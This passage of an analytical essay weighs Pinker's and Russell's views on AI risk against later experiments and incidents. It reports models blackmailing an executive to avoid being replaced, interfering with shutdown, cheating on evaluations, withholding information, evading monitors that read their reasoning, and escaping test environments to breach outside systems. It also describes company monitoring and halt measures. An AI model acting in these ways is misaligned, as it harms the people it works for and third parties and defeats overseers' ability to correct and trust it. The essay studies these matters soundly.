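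Neither example shows how strong such subgoals would be. A machine with a small job and a deadline would gain little by seizing a power station. Russell granted that designers could reduce the risk by adding instructions, such as not to spend money, but he thought the same problem would arise from whatever the instructions left out.

### Bridges, chips and safety culture

Pinker's second reason for calling the scenarios self-refuting was that nobody would give an untested machine so much power. He points out in the 2019 chapter that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. He complains that people who fear AI write as if this had never happened.

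Pinker likes to quote Russell's remark that no one talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker concludes that AI that avoids idiotic failures is simply AI. Russell argues that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, such as the nuclear engineer who asks what would happen if the molten sodium met the water. Refusing to discuss such failures reminded Russell of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl. Russell's argument is stronger, since many safety rules exist because somebody complained about a dangerous machine.

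Torres and Pinker had a similar dispute over the Y2K bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that computers would fail in 2000. Pinker treated this as a false alarm that cost $100 billion, noting that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems. Torres replied that the news report Pinker cited also included a US Senate finding that the preparations had averted a crisis, though perhaps with 30 per cent overspending. Pinker's comparison is decent evidence that much of the work was unnecessary, but it can't show that all of it was, because those who did nothing may have relied less on old software.

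Learning from accident statistics also takes many accidents, each small enough for society to survive. Cars killed many people while engineers learned to make them safer. If society did not survive the first serious failure of a very powerful AI, nobody could learn from it. But Russell thought in 2020 that there would probably be early warnings, which would make Pinker's kind of learning more feasible.

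Testing has limits even for an ordinary chip. Russell recalled that Intel tested its Pentium processor on billions of calculations and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic. (He remembered the flaw as being in multiplication, but the notorious 1994 flaw was in division.) About one random division in nine billion came out wrong, so even three billion random trials would probably have missed it. Russell prefers formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. A chip's specification is arithmetic, but for an AI acting in the world, somebody would have to specify which futures people would be pleased with, which is the original problem of giving it the right goal.

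Russell's example of a wrong goal came from an online argument with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun said that only very stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell suggested click-through, a measure of how often users click on what a system shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. So a company with many capable engineers had made the mistake that LeCun attributed only to very stupid people. The company also noticed the mistake and corrected it, as Pinker would expect, but its system couldn't resist correction.

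Pinker thinks false alarms do harm. He argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power has kept countries from adopting it on the scale that France did, and that wider use would have helped greatly with climate change. He also mocked the idea that a tiny chance of extinction justifies any expense, because then we should guard against "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. Russell also disagrees about nuclear power. He thinks Chernobyl shows that people turned against it, and lost its benefits, because the industry had not taken the risks seriously enough.

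### A machine that has to ask

Russell wants designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes machines that aim at what people want, are uncertain about what that is, and look for evidence in what people say and do.

Such a machine might have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people will like its plan, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that they will hate it, which would be worth −10. Going ahead at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine first lets someone who knows whether people will like the plan stop a bad one, a bad plan is worth 0 instead of −10, and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. Russell and three colleagues published a general version of this argument in 2017.

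The advantage disappears if the machine is too confident that the plan is good. Let *p* be the machine's probability that the plan is good, and *e* the chance that the person judges it wrongly. Waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, and going ahead is worth 20*p* − 10, so waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The machine therefore defers to people only while it estimates that they are less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that was 95 per cent sure would override somebody who errs one time in ten. That might be fine if its confidence were justified, but a machine that was wrong about human preferences could be just as confident.

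Russell admitted to another weakness. Anything the machine does will change people's preferences a little, so the machine could make its task easier by getting us to want things that are easy to supply. He thinks the simple algorithms that choose what people see on social media already learn to manipulate them in this way. But a ban on all influence would go too far, since Pinker's escalator of reason also works by changing what people want. Russell said nobody knows which changes should count as reasonable, and he wasn't optimistic that the problem would be easy to solve.

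### Russell's growing alarm

Despite their arguments, Pinker and Russell agreed on a lot in 2020. Both thought that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would reach a limit without older ideas from AI. Russell was reasonably confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, which was later than most experts expected. He didn't find it "particularly plausible" that it would destroy us, because people would probably get early warnings and then either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. Pinker said he agreed with most of Russell's assessment, but he disliked the word "existential".

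Russell has since become much more alarmed. He gave evidence in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that people might accept a risk of extinction of about 1 in 100 million a year. He didn't know how the economist Daron Acemoglu had arrived at 25 per cent, and he thought it very difficult to put a reliable figure on the risk. But his argument barely depends on having one, because even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, spread over a century, is about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 10,000 times his limit. Pinker can dismiss such estimates as moods, but he still has to give a reason to think the risk is that low. However, the limit is so strict that it is hard to see how anyone could show that a powerful new technology meets it.

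In a January interview with Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026), Russell said that companies should have to prove that superintelligent AI is safe and benefits people. He conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. A month later, he said he believed that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that none can do it alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

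This is probably a bigger problem for Pinker than the paperclips, because his safety culture depends on people having time to test and regulate what they build. He evidently doesn't assume that AI companies have such a culture. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic, a leading developer, "not a safe AI company".

Companies do sometimes stop. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after its tests showed the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time."

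## What the behaviour of AI models shows so far

In 2020, Pinker and Russell were arguing about machines that nobody had built, so they talked about phones, bees and bridges. Researchers can now give AI models the chance to share or free-ride, or to follow or break rules, and count how often they do each. The results are hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows whether points in a game are worth anything to a language model.

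### Does reasoning make models more cooperative?

If the escalator of reason worked on machines, models that reason more should cooperate more. Early tests found the opposite.

Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them in a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do.

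They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played 100 single-round games of this kind and 100 of a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how many times each model cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
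| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but only slightly for Claude, where the same model was tested with a feature off and on. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so the gap between them may not come from the thinking itself. The results from GPT-4o alone are better evidence. When Li and Shirado made it write out its reasoning in 15 steps, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. But in the one sequence of steps they describe, the last was to "ensure self-interest", which the instructions had never mentioned. The model may have treated collecting points as its task because the game had points.

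They also had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling them how many there would be. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating almost fully, while groups of o1 cooperated about a fifth of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. So o1 wasn't especially good at being selfish, since a far-sighted selfish player would have tried to keep the cooperation going.

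In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer version with seven copies of a model, 15 rounds and 20 tokens per player in each round. Players could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in the original experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

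The same table of results, however, hardly suggests that more reasoning always makes a model greedier. OpenAI's o3-mini has three reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the lowest to 11.1 on the middle one and 12.6 on the highest. The researchers could afford only one run at the highest setting, though, and nearly 30 per cent of the choices in it were free-riding.

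An older experiment comes closer to Pinker's argument from consistency. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of the same model shared a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches in private and then talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. Each agent could therefore take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. Across this and two similar scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for a full year in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never managed it.

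The researchers then reminded each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based this on the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" On average the resource lasted four months longer. This looks like a small example of Pinker's "escalator of reason", but the reminder also contained a number that many of the models couldn't work out. Models that were better at that calculation made the resource last longer without a reminder, so the reminder may have helped more by supplying the number than by prompting moral reasoning. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), several small models did no better with the reminder. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more, which fits Pinker's emphasis on persuasion.

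By 2026 the contrast between ordinary and reasoning models had faded. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four one-off dilemmas. The five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that followed instructions should have defected.

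On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 under the original rules. The average rose to 59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and to 80 when they could make binding contracts to pay one another for cooperating. In a simulation where successful models displaced unsuccessful ones, both arrangements brought the average to about 99. The models mostly justified cooperating as being to their own advantage.

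That is good evidence for Pinker's view that institutions can make selfish reasoners behave decently. It doesn't test Hume's case, though, because no player was strong enough to ignore a contract.

Reasoning seems to help models understand what a game rewards. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models adjusted more to a partner's strategy than ordinary ones. In a game where cooperating is always the best move, the reasoning models cooperated every time, while the ordinary models didn't. This resembles the human experiments in which higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate only when it benefited them.

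A model's training may matter more to how cooperative it is than its reasoning or size. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at thinking strategically, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have worked out that it could defect without retaliation.

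The exact percentages call for some caution because the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, while the other models also played one another. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and less than 5 per cent after a betrayal, so its average cooperation rate depends heavily on how its opponents play.

AI models can also fail to cooperate in ways that selfishness can't easily explain. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue. Each copy lost nothing by passing on information that others needed. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, and the weaker o3-mini 50 per cent. Across eight models they found no significant link between capability and performance, though eight is too few to rule one out.

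To find the cause, the researchers automated each half of the exchange in turn. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the work. When the software made the requests and the models answered them, o3 reached 15 per cent, and the researchers concluded that it was withholding information. But o3-mini also fell in that condition, from 50 to 17 per cent, even though it had answered nearly all requests in the ordinary game, so the automated requests may have confused the models.

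None of these models is a good stand-in for people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or cooperated far more often than the 20 to 50 per cent found in human studies. We can use the games to assess general claims that intelligence brings kindness, but not to determine whether reasoning made people less violent.

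### Do models pursue goals nobody gave them?

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs when they also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Telling models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. In other staged tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

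Nobody had asked for blackmail, so this looks like an example of Omohundro's argument that survival is a means to a goal. But the researchers had put the secret in front of the model and removed most of the gentler options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Claude blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was a test. It is worrying if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, but a model that treats an obviously staged scenario as real may just be continuing the story.

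Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They called for proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". That standard seems fair, and tests of ordinary cheating come closer to meeting it, because models cheat without a dramatic scenario and researchers can count how often they do it over many tasks.

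In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

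Several of the most capable models cheated least, which Pinker could find somewhat encouraging. But a ranking like this doesn't show whether intelligence or training is responsible. A strong model may cheat less because it understands the task better, or because its developer put more effort into training it not to cheat. The developers with the strongest models also tend to have the most money and staff for that training, so we would expect much the same ranking under either explanation.

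A strong model may also cheat less because it can do the work honestly. If so, it could cheat again when the tasks get harder. Researchers would have to train models of different ability in the same way, or the same model in different ways, to tell these explanations apart.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user asked for it for a computer-security class.

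This is the clearest evidence here for the orthogonality thesis, because a small amount of training changed the model's apparent values without making it much more or less intelligent. It also challenges the expectation that designers will simply leave bad goals out, since these researchers had trained the model on bad code, not on hostility. The effect was weaker in some other models, and disturbing answers don't show that a model has a lasting plan. But in August 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported a similar effect, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

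Other results give little sign that intelligence alone will solve the problem. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute looked at tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and there was no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. One model, given a task that a mistake had made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

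Misunderstanding can't explain all of this. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33 per cent when the instructions didn't mention cheating. It fell to 8.5 per cent when they listed banned actions and warned that cheating meant failure, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Pinker is right that clear instructions help a lot. Russell's worry is about the misbehaviour that remains, and about anything that nobody thought to put on the list.

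These models seem to have cheated to complete the task, not to gain power for themselves. Their behaviour is closer to the pursuit of a misspecified goal, which Russell warns about, than to the alpha-male drive for dominance that Pinker says people project onto AI.

Comparing successive models from one company removes some but not all of the differences in training. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its very low rate of cheating is encouraging, but those skills make its behaviour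 harder to measure.

### Do companies catch the failures?

Pinker expects people to notice when technology goes wrong and to change the rules. In July 2026 they had an unusually clear chance to do so. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

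OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were aligned. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Software had to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff had to stop the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

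A month later a research model gained limited access to the internet anyway. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without any live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also argue in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe, and the model must undergo a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

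Pinker can reasonably cite these events as support for his view. The failures did limited damage, the company disclosed them and stopped expensive work, and each round of safeguards was stricter than the last. Engineers made cars and factories safer in much the same way, but over decades instead of months.

Russell's side can point out that the August measures didn't prevent the September failure, and that the first failure had already harmed Hugging Face. The faster shutdown also helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Some of the monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company knew of this weakness and had designed its training to reduce it.

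Judging safeguards by the failures they caught is also a problem, because the ones they missed may not be on record. Suppose a company has a 99 per cent chance of catching each dangerous failure before it does serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of the first 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If its chance of catching each one is 99.9 per cent, the chance of catching all 100 is about 90 per cent. Whether such a record is good enough depends on how bad a single miss could be, which Pinker and Russell disagree about.

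The companies also had a lot of discretion. Axios reported that the federal government's process for reviewing their models was voluntary and that the government hadn't published the details. Air travel became safer with help from investigators and regulators who didn't work for the airlines. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing, but it decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

Outside criticism is another part of the safety culture Pinker describes. In November he signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accusing Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

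Pinker can sign this without believing AI is likely to destroy humanity, just as people can criticise unsafe airlines without expecting the end of the world. His opponents can reply that Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, and that if even Anthropic isn't safe, the culture he relies on is not yet in place. Two weeks later, Anthropic's models were among those that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Both judgements can be right, because a company can sell well-behaved models while taking large risks with the ones it is still building.
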